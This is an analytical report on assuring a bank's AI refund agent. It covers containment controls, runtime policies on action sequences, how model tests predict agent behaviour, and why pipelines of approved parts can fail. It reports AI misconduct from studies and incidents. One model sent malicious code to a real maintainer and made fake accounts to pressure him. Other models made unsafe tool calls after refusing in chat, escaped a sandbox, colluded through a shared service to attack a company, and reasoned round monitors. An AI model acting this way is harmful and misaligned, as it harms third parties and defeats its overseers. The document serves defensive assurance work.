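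Each hosted agent's profile then cites the baseline and inherits its controls. Suppose the bank runs 20 agents on a platform that prevents any of them from paying out more than $200 without approval. An independent assessor can verify that limit once for all 20. If a tester later finds one agent that can get around it, the baseline and all 20 profiles become void. To avoid voiding profiles needlessly, the platform must also track which agents depend on which parts, so that an update to one tool affects only the agents that use it.

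This is an efficient way to assure containment, but the baseline contains no evidence about whether any agent does its job well. If all 20 agents share a model that misreads dates, they can all stay within the platform's limits and still get their cases wrong. The draft has no equivalent baseline for a shared model. Its closest proposal is that agents could share catalogues of evidence about reusable capabilities, though each deployment would still need its own profile.

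### What US bank examiners consider

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, announcing it in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, following a recent executive order. The OCC defines it as the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, plus their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term can therefore include an ordinary fraud filter and doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people. According to a footnote, the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 left out.

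The OCC's framework has sixteen components under six pillars. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank can't claim to comply with the framework, but can use it to learn what examiners may ask about.

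| Pillar | What it addresses | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may carry out | It may refund account fees and reply to the customer |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | The bank loses up to $200, or a customer doesn't get money she is owed |
| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | The ceiling, narrow credentials, validation of the model |
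| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | The head of complaints, and staff who recheck 500 decisions a month |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures, contains them and recovers | Employees take over the queue when someone switches the agent off |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Regular attempts to exceed the ceiling |

Model risk management is only one of the sixteen components and belongs to the control pillar. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that some of its principles "may be instructive" and that a bank may adapt how often and how independently it validates. The monitoring component requires more than a simple error rate because it covers rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

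The OCC suggests that banks may classify risk by the potential consequences, how much agency they transfer to the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

This challenges the idea of starting with the model, because it puts the use first. A bank that began with the model might spend months studying the best one on the market, only to use it for meeting summaries. Starting with the consequences is a better way to allocate effort, because the bank can find out how much evidence about the model it needs before paying for any. But this doesn't mean the bank can skip the model when the stakes are high. The OCC itself suggests more independent validation for more consequential uses.

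Sophistication also affects the consequences, because a control that stops a weak model may not stop a strong one. Hsu and colleagues cite CNN's July 2026 report about an OpenAI test model that escaped and broke into a real company's server as evidence that teams don't always measure how far their own agents can reach. The refund agent is easier to contain because it can only request a few tools with fixed inputs. If the vendor let it write and run its own code, the bank would need to know much more about the model's capabilities before trusting the limits around it.

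### Rules about sequences of actions

Suppose a customer called Ann Lee complains about a fee. The agent searches by name, opens the account of a different Ann Lee, and sends the first one a list of recent charges from that account. The agent is allowed to read accounts and write to customers, so a check on either tool call alone would miss that the two together disclose one customer's transactions to another.

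A rule against this might be that once the agent has opened an account, it may write only to the address on file for that account. Software can enforce the rule only if it remembers which account the agent opened. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call such rules "policies on paths", where a path is the sequence of steps an agent has taken on a task. They write a policy as a function

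π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A policy takes the agent's identity (A), its path so far (P), the action it proposes (s\*), and a shared record of what other agents have done (Σ), and returns the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. A system prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it makes a bad sequence less likely but doesn't check for one.

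To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that the action breaks at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each return 0.05, v is 0.40, so the software might block an action that is probably fine under every policy. The formula is also correct only if the policies fail independently, and two rules about customer data often won't. No one has collected enough labelled data to make the scores true probabilities. But most of the rules that organisations need have yes-or-no answers, like the one for Ann Lee, and these difficulties don't affect them. Two of the three authors work at Kyvvu, which sells this kind of software, and the paper reports no experiments.

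Kaptein and colleagues argue that only a check at runtime can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. This is true for an agent that keeps both permissions, but the bank can sometimes remove the problem. For each complaint, it could issue a new credential that opens only the accounts of the customer who complained. The agent then can't read the other Ann Lee's charges, so the bank doesn't need a rule about where it may send them. Rules about paths are more useful when an agent needs broad access to do its job.

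Several research groups published software for such rules in autumn 2026. *Sapien* (2026) permits a tool call only if the whole sequence so far fits an allowed pattern, and it can compare values from different steps, as the rule for Ann Lee requires. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that an irreversible action needs prior approval for the specific object it affects, so a supervisor's approval of one refund wouldn't authorize another. *ActGov* (2026) condenses the history into a short record of the relevant facts and checks each call against it.

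*LEANGUARD* (2026) goes furthest towards proof, with machine-checked proofs that its software applies each rule exactly as written for every possible history. It also doesn't accept text in a tool's output as evidence, so a retrieved document saying a manager had approved a refund would not satisfy a rule that requires approval. The proofs hold whatever the model outputs, but they don't show that the bank chose the right rules or that the trusted records are accurate.

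Some of these systems still use a language model in the check. *MENTOR* (2026) uses one to turn requests and some tool outputs into labels that its rules can process, and *Sapien* can refer some conditions to one. If that model labels a fraud complaint as a fee complaint, the software will apply the wrong rule even though it is working as designed. The bank would then need evidence about the labelling model as well as the agent's model. Kaptein and colleagues want the policies themselves to be deterministic, so that an auditor can enter the same facts and get the same decision.

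A check can prevent an action only if it runs before the action. Checks on logs can only find violations afterwards, but Kaptein and colleagues note that they may be the only option for an organisation that doesn't control the system running the agent. The bank is partly in this position. Its own systems receive the account lookups and refund requests, so it can enforce rules about those. But the vendor's software sends the replies, so the bank can't stop a letter to the wrong Ann Lee unless it routes the letters through its own mail system.

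### What containment can and can't establish

To find out what containment proves, one can imagine replacing the model with the worst one possible, which requests as many harmful refunds as it can. With the controls in the profile, the bank could still claim that no refund exceeds $200, that no fee is refunded twice, and that no money goes to any account but the complaining customer's. One counterexample would disprove any of these claims. As with the ceiling alone, the evidence would be code, settings and failed attacks, along with a check that the agent has no other route to the money.

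Containment can also limit the total loss, but only loosely. At 100,000 complaints a year, the bank receives about 274 a day. If half are justified and the average fee is $35, it owes about $4,800 a day in refunds. A spending cap has to leave room for busy days, so the bank might set it at $8,000. The worst possible model could then lose the bank up to $8,000 a day, through refunds that each look ordinary, until someone noticed.

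The cap also can't ensure that the money goes to the right people. Suppose two customers each say that a branch employee promised to waive a $35 fee. Only one is telling the truth, and there is no record of either conversation. If the agent refunds the liar and turns the honest customer away, every control has still worked, because the refund is under the ceiling, it goes into the account of the person who complained, and the log is complete. By the earlier probability test, the gap between a sound and an unsound model stays wide for complaints like these.

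Software can't block a wrongful refusal unless the vendor makes refusal an action. If the agent has to call a "decline" tool before it turns anyone away, the harness can hold those cases for an employee to review. But software can't identify which refusals are wrong, so the bank must rely on the employee's judgement or on another model, which needs its own assurance evidence.

Suppose the agent gets 1% of its 100,000 decisions wrong, and the errors split evenly between wrong refunds and wrong refusals. The 500 wrong refunds cost about $17,500 a year. The bank may well accept that as a cost of running the agent, and tighter spending limits could reduce it. In the other 500 cases, the agent refuses to pay customers money the bank owes them, and spending limits don't help those customers.

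## How well model tests predict what agents do

Only a model that judges complaints better, or a person who checks its work, can help those 500 customers. The bank would like to use published test results to choose a better model, but safety tests mostly grade the text a model writes, and the refund agent's model also requests actions. Researchers study whether test results predict what an agent does by putting different models into the same agent, or by giving one model the same request with and without tools.

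### Different models in the same agent

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, compared the security of 34 models in ten agents without building the complete agents. Because a model retains nothing between calls, they could freeze each agent at the moment when an attacker's text reaches the model and swap in each model there.

To collect attacks, the researchers ran a game in which 947 people tried to make the agents misbehave. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, and the researchers kept the 210 that worked best. Each agent had three versions: one with a basic system prompt, one with a stricter prompt, and one in which the same model checked the output. The researchers tested each model with 21 attacks on each version of each agent and ran every attack five times, for a total of 3,150 trials per model. A model's score was the average success of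 the attacks against it, so a lower score was better.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model in all three versions. Reasoning before answering made most models more secure, though not the very smallest. A model's size made no meaningful difference. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked 8th and 14th. The ranking also changed with the type of task.

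*HarnessRisk* found that safety rankings can change substantially between harnesses, which seems to conflict with the stable result for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Bazinska and colleagues varied only a small part of the harness: the prompt, the surrounding text and one check. They also didn't compare their scores with the behaviour of complete agents. They argue that a model that fails at one step will also be weak over many steps, which makes a bad score more informative than a good one. Newer models may also look better than they should, because the players had practised on seven older ones.

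### The same request in chat and with tools

BrowserART, a 2024 benchmark for agents that control a web browser, provided early evidence that chat results might not carry over to agents. According to Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026), a GPT-4o agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours when people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Cartagena and Teixeira again found that models which refuse a request in chat often carry it out once they have tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports cases where a model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway. The bank would miss such calls if it monitored only the agent's letters to customers.

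Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared how five openly available models behaved in chat and with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request had a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because a required approval was missing.

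The table gives the results for the 384 harmful requests without the added pressure. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after refusing in chat | Unsafe tool call after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
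| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call if it had refused the same request in chat. The risk fell by half for Llama, but only from 62% to 52% for Qwen. The overall refusal rate is still a poor way to compare models, because Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat but behaved very differently as agents.

Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom uses tools. It made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. An agent that does nothing would score well on a test like this, but at the bank it would turn away customers with valid claims.

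The harness also affected how often models made unsafe calls after a chat refusal. Replacing a neutral system prompt with one that included safety reminders cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama. For Qwen it fell only from 63% to 39%, so a vendor couldn't rely on reminders alone.

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models. In each one they found a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests and is related to refusing. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were available. If one picks an unsafe run and a safe run at random, the signal is weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. The published rates imply that knowing whether the model refused in chat would give only about 54% to 61% on the same scale, where a coin toss gives 50%. (The samples may not be identical.)

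This is good evidence that some measurements of a model predict what it does as an agent, provided they are taken while the model is doing the agent's task. But this measurement requires access to the model's internals, which the bank's vendor lacks because it rents its model. The signal is also more useful for monitoring than for control. When Gupta and colleagues restored it to its chat level, only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls disappeared in four of the models. In Gemma, 90% disappeared, but almost always because the model stopped using tools.

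The experiment has some limits. Part of the gap may come from wording, because the prompts for the tool versions mentioned specific tools and the chat prompts didn't. *Mind the GAP* cites earlier work that found a mismatch between what models said and did over 30% of the time in text-only scenarios, which also suggests that tools aren't the whole cause. The five models tested are much weaker than those most vendors rent.

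### The AISI incident

A much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, showed a similar gap in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave it a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

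In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. According to the *Incident Report*, AISI's security team discovered the problem by noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems, so a check outside the model caught the behavior.

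In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", a simulated character in the exercise. One might therefore think that it had simply made a factual mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task, at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code.
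2. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. If a factual mistake had caused the attacks, the clarifications should have stopped them.

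Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. They note that such an instruction would normally be in the system prompt or the user's request, where a model might follow it more reliably. Still, the result is a good reason for the bank to enforce its $200 ceiling in the payment system.

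Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's explanations of whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of simulation, though many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial world, although the year was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

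Six of the seven models in the researchers' main comparison frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depends on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Interviewing a model is therefore a poor way to validate an agent. The bank could ask the model whether customers with various stories deserve a refund, and get excellent answers, without learning what it would do halfway through a difficult case. Reading the model's reasoning has limits too. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in a separate incident, Anthropic found its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model justified its actions in its reasoning.

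### Eight models in the same hundred scenarios

To see whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models the same 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. When a model stopped before that point, they analysed why.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
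|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
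| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The set-up was the same for every model, so this is strong evidence that the choice of model can matter a great deal. An agent with these tools and no other protection would be much more dangerous with Mythos 5 than with Opus 5.

The individual percentages are harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found practical obstacles, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs, and might have gone further with a higher limit. GPT-6 Astra's output stated in 89% of its runs that the tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real ones.

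The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models got better results because they behave better or just because they are better at recognising a test.

Two tests of the same agent can also give different results. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in about one of its 300 runs and GPT-5.5 in none of its 500, yet both frequently continued the attack in the replay of the real incident. Some of the difference arises because preparing an attack counted as continuing it in the replay. The models also joined an attack that was already under way, which is probably easier than starting one. A system test that begins with no attack under way may therefore be misleading too, which is a problem for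 the view that one can test the system and skip the model.

AISI found in July 2026 that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking exercises, and that more capable models from the same developer didn't consistently cheat more or less. It attributes the differences in cheating largely to how developers train their models. This is a reason for the bank to ask the laboratory about training, which a capability score doesn't reveal.

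### Defects that ordinary tests miss

Mythos 5 was already in use when AISI tested it in July, so Anthropic's testing before release had not led to a fix for whatever was wrong with it, although it had partly detected the problem. In a September 2026 review of similar incidents, Anthropic identified two recurring faults, a tendency to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task. It had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, but considered the incidents more serious.

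A vendor who read those system cards carefully would have learned what kind of failure to expect, but not how severe it would be. The vendor could then test its own agent for that kind of failure. At the bank, the test might be a complaint that the agent can close quickly only by ignoring a note that the customer has already had a refund.

Somebody could also plant a defect by slipping harmful examples into the training data. AISI says its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests this may be easier than people had believed. If the defect appears only when a complaint contains a particular phrase, ordinary tests of the model or the agent will almost certainly miss it, so the bank would have to rely on someone who can examine the training data or the model's internals.

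### What happened when Singapore tested applications

The main evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. The pilot paired organisations already using generative AI applications with specialist testing firms, according to its report, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Damazo-Santos (2025), in *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*, reports that 17 organisations and 16 testers took part, in ten industries. One of the main lessons was that testing an application is very different from testing the language model in it.

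According to TechNode Global, the organisers found that the risks often depended on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation. Testers struggled to narrow these risks down to specific tests, and the organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life. An article from EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, adds that human experts were essential at every stage, including interpreting the results.

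This fits the bank's experience with branch refunds. But the pilot tested applications without comparing each one with its bare model, so we can't use it to work out how many faults a good test of the model would have caught, or how often a model with better scores produced a better application.

### Designing a better comparison

For now, a vendor choosing a model should give the most weight to tests that use the agent's own prompt and tools, even if the tools are simulated, and then to results from other agents that do similar work. Refusal rates in chat and general capability scores are weak guides, and a model's own account of what it would do is weaker still. Nobody has yet shown how accurately any of these predicts an agent's error rate in ordinary work, such as deciding refunds.

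Gupta and colleagues changed the wording and the tools together. A better study would vary them separately, testing chat wording and tool wording each with and without tools available. It should include harmless requests, so that a model can't score well by doing nothing. It should also start some runs mid-task, after something has gone wrong, because the AISI replay shows how much that can matter.

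The study should distinguish what an agent says, what it attempts and what it brings about, as *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* does. The refund agent might promise a customer money she isn't owed, request the payment, or succeed in paying it. If researchers record only completed payments, a harness that blocks all improper ones will make every model look equally good.

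Testing whether model scores predict agents' conduct requires many models. With five, the correlation between the two must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 34, the number Bazinska and colleagues used, a correlation of 0.34 is enough.

The vendor can run a smaller version for its own agent, using 3,000 past complaints that staff found justified. It could give the model each complaint twice, once with the records and a plain question about whether the customer is owed a refund, and once as a live case for the agent with simulated tools. Suppose the model gets 40 complaints right only when asked and 10 right only when acting. Its accuracy is then one percentage point lower when acting, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

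Someone should then read those 50 complaints. If the agent failed because the software had cut off the end of a long letter, the vendor can fix that itself. If the model had the whole letter and the right records, and had answered correctly when asked, the vendor should change the prompt and try again. If that doesn't work, the vendor should look for another model.

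## Why a pipeline of approved parts can still fail

Suppose the vendor finds a good model and the refund agent passes its tests. The bank then connects the agent to a model that scores complaints for fraud and an agent that emails customers, which have also passed their tests. Approving these three parts separately doesn't amount to approving the pipeline, because small error rates add up from step to step and parts that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined.

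### How errors add up

Take a pipeline of ten steps that each succeed 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.98^10 = 0.817

so an error rate of 2% per step becomes 18.3% for the pipeline.

Overlapping errors raise this figure, as they did for the refund agent's own three steps. If every step fails on the same 2% of complaints (perhaps the long, rambling ones), the pipeline handles the other 98% correctly. If no two steps fail on the same complaint, it handles only 80% correctly, so assuming independent errors gives a result close to the worst case.

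The 98% applies only when each step receives correct input. If one step makes a mistake, the next works from it and may build on it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this like the spread of an infection. In its model, a mistake spreads through a group of agents if the rate at which they adopt it, multiplied by a measure of how densely they are connected, exceeds the rate at which they drop it. In some of the paper's experiments, agents hardly ever dropped a mistake.

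A later step that catches errors can make a pipeline much more reliable. If a final check catches 80% of each step's errors, the chance of an uncaught error falls to 0.4% per step, and a ten-step pipeline succeeds 96.1% of the time (0.996^10). *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a bound for checks of this kind, but the derivation relies on the assumptions that the steps' errors are independent and that the check catches about the same share of errors from every step.

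If the check is another language model, though, overlap makes it less effective, because both models may make the same mistakes. Two models that are each wrong on 2% of complaints will both be wrong on 0.04% if their errors are independent. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong on 1%, 25 times as many.

The overlap found among forecasting agents appears in other tasks too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 maths problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%. No system that votes or picks among these models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. Voting can also do worse than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models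 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on their mistakes.

Chen's ceiling doesn't apply to a ledger lookup or an employee, because neither has to choose from the models' answers.

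Putting one agent in charge of checking the others also seems to help, though how much depends on the measure. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. It reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 when agents work separately and software simply joins their outputs, and 4.4 when a central agent reviews the work. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

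### Two safe agents and one leak

Suppose one agent at the bank can read customer records but can't send anything outside, and another can email anyone but can't read records. Neither can disclose customer data to outsiders alone, but they can do it together if the first can pass text to the second.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this into a theorem. His framework has four ingredients:

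- *Capabilities*, such as reading records or sending email.
- *Rules* of the form (S, T), meaning that anyone who has every capability in the set S also gets those in the set T.
- The *closure* of a starting set A, written cl(A), which is everything one can obtain from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears.
- A *forbidden set* F. A set of capabilities A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing in F.

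The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof is a single example with three capabilities: reading records (u₁), sending external email (u₂), and disclosing records to outsiders (f), which is forbidden. The only rule is ({u₁, u₂}, {f}), meaning that u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

1. The first agent has only u₁. The rule needs u₂ as well, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
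2. The second agent has only u₂, and cl({u₂}) = {u₂} is safe for the same reason.
3. Together they have both, so the rule applies and cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

No smaller example exists, because this failure requires two starting capabilities, a separate forbidden one, and a rule with at least two prerequisites. If every rule had only one prerequisite, the pair could reach only what one of the agents could already reach alone.

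This proves that separate checks of this kind can't guarantee a safe combination. It doesn't show that most combinations are unsafe, or how often an unsafe one will cause harm. The framework treats an agent as either having a capability or lacking it, so its central result includes no probabilities and it doesn't describe how a model behaves. It also pools the agents' capabilities, so the example doesn't apply to two agents that can't pass anything to each other.

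The result also depends on what an approval contains. Suppose the email agent's approval had read "safe provided that nobody sends it customer records". Connecting the two agents would then break that assumption, and comparing assumptions with guarantees would reveal the problem. Spera distinguishes his theorem from that kind of reasoning because neither agent breaks its guarantee. This is true, but the bank would still have learned of the problem from a well-written approval. The theorem is a strong argument against unconditional approvals but a weaker one against approving parts at all.

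Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old, and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. He also examined 900 recorded runs of tool-using systems and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities together. So rules with several prerequisites are common, though most of them are presumably harmless. (Spera works at Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the methods.)

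In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked directly for harmful combinations in agents whose harnesses update themselves, for example by adding to the agent's memory or rewriting its prompt. In one illustration, a prompt update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and a memory update allows the group to use an additional bank account. Either change is fine alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

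Researchers paired updates to different parts of an agent's harness and kept only the pairs where the original agent was safe and each update alone was safe and didn't reduce performance. On a set of banking tasks, 22 of the 157 remaining pairs (14%) caused a safety violation when combined. Testing every pair isn't enough either, because in 15 of 138 groups of three updates, the three together were unsafe even though each update and each pair was safe. None of the updates was designed as an attack. The rates were much lower on a broader benchmark, at 19 of 1,243 pairs and 3 of 578 groups of three, so the 14% isn't a general estimate. All the tests also used one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B.

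### Does the arrangement matter more than the model?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety and fairness depend on the "interaction topology" (who sees whose output, and in what order), not on the model's scale or alignment. If they are right, a bank can't rely on a good enough model to prevent failures caused by how its agents are arranged.

The researchers tested loan decisions using 5,760 artificial applications, one for each combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents, acting as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, judged each application, and all four ran on the same model. In the sequential arrangement, each agent saw the earlier agents' opinions and the last one decided. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders for two models and eight orders for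 a third. In the parallel arrangement, the agents worked separately and a judge, also a language model, decided.

| Model | Lowest and highest approval rate across orders | Approval rate with a judge | With a judge: low-credit and high-credit applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% and 95% | 98% | 95% and 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% and 93% | 82% | 75% and 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72% and 93% | Not reported | Not reported |

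Bajaj and colleagues describe three failures. *Ordering instability* is the spread in the second column. With the smallest model, changing only the order moved the approval rate by 59 percentage points. *Information cascades* occur when later agents follow earlier ones whether or not those are right. The small model's agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while the large models' agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. *Functional collapse* occurred in the small model with a judge, which approved nearly everyone. This made the groups' approval rates look fair but made the system useless for judging risk.

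This is good evidence that the arrangement can change outcomes a lot, and any bank that chains agents together should test what happens when it reverses their order. But the experiments don't show that the arrangement matters more than the model, and some results suggest that it doesn't. Going from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters cut the spread across orders from 59 points to 22, contrary to the claim in the paper's main text that the effect strengthens with scale. The collapse occurred only in the smallest model. No experiment varied alignment while holding everything else constant. The spreads in the main text also differ from those in the appendix, with 14 points rather than 22 for the 70B model.

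The cascade result is the most worrying for stronger models, but four copies of one capable model may agree because each would have reached the same decision independently. Checking whether they defer to one another requires comparing each agent's decision in the pipeline with the one it makes alone, and Bajaj and colleagues publish no figures for that comparison.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) better compares the effects of arrangement and model, because it tested six models on harmful requests in several arrangements. With GPT-4o controlling a web browser, the share of harmful tasks completed ranged from 3% to 38% depending on the arrangement. The worst arrangement had a coordinator that split the work between two specialists. Hagag and colleagues think specialists refuse less because each sees only a small, innocent-looking piece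 of the request. When they kept that arrangement and changed the model, the rate ranged from at most 3% for GPT-5.4 to 42% for Llama 70B. So arrangement and model mattered about equally, and the strongest model mostly avoided completing harmful tasks in an arrangement where weaker models completed many. But even strong models did worse with simple delegation on desktop tasks.

No arrangement was safest for every task. For browser tasks, passing work down a chain was less risky than using a coordinator with four specialists, but for writing code it was more than twice as risky. Usefulness did not predict safety either. GPT-4o's specialists completed slightly more of the harmless browser tasks than a single agent, but also about three to four times as many of the harmful ones.

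Kim and colleagues found similarly mixed results for ordinary performance. The model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in success, and adding detailed measures of coordination raised this only to 37.3%. But central coordination improved average success on financial analysis by 81%, whereas separate agents cut success on a planning task set in Minecraft by 70%. Large effects in opposite directions can nearly cancel out in an average, so a bank learns little from the average and has to test its own arrangement on its own task.

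### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The researchers chose which agents could communicate in these experiments, but agents in a real system may find connections that nobody planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. The agents shared a software installation service that didn't keep its users' activity separate. Roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on a real company, Hugging Face. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone.

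Testing each agent alone would not have revealed what the group could do, and a diagram of the approved connections would have left out the one that mattered. The refund agent has far fewer tools than those agents had. But if one of the bank's agents can write in a case-notes field that another can read, the two are connected, whether or not anyone intended it.

### When parts can combine safely

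Safe combinations are still possible, and Spera's framework includes a way to recognise them. He calls a set of capabilities *minimal unsafe* if it is unsafe but removing any one capability would make it safe. A group of individually safe agents is safe exactly when their combined capabilities don't include a whole minimal unsafe set. In the example, the only such set is reading records plus sending external email, so the bank has to keep those two capabilities apart.

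Finding every minimal unsafe set is hard for large systems, but a bank with 12 capabilities has only 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Writing the rules is harder. If nobody realises that two capabilities together allow a third, the combination will pass the check.

The bank can't keep records and email completely apart, because customers need letters about their accounts, but it can strictly limit what passes between them. Suppose the refund agent may send the email agent only a case number, one of ten types of letter, and an amount up to $200. Software rejects anything else and looks up the customer's address itself. For any one case, the email agent can then receive only about 200,000 different messages, counting every amount in cents. The email agent still chooses the letter's wording, but if it has no other access to the records, it can't disclose anything else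 from them, whatever either model outputs.

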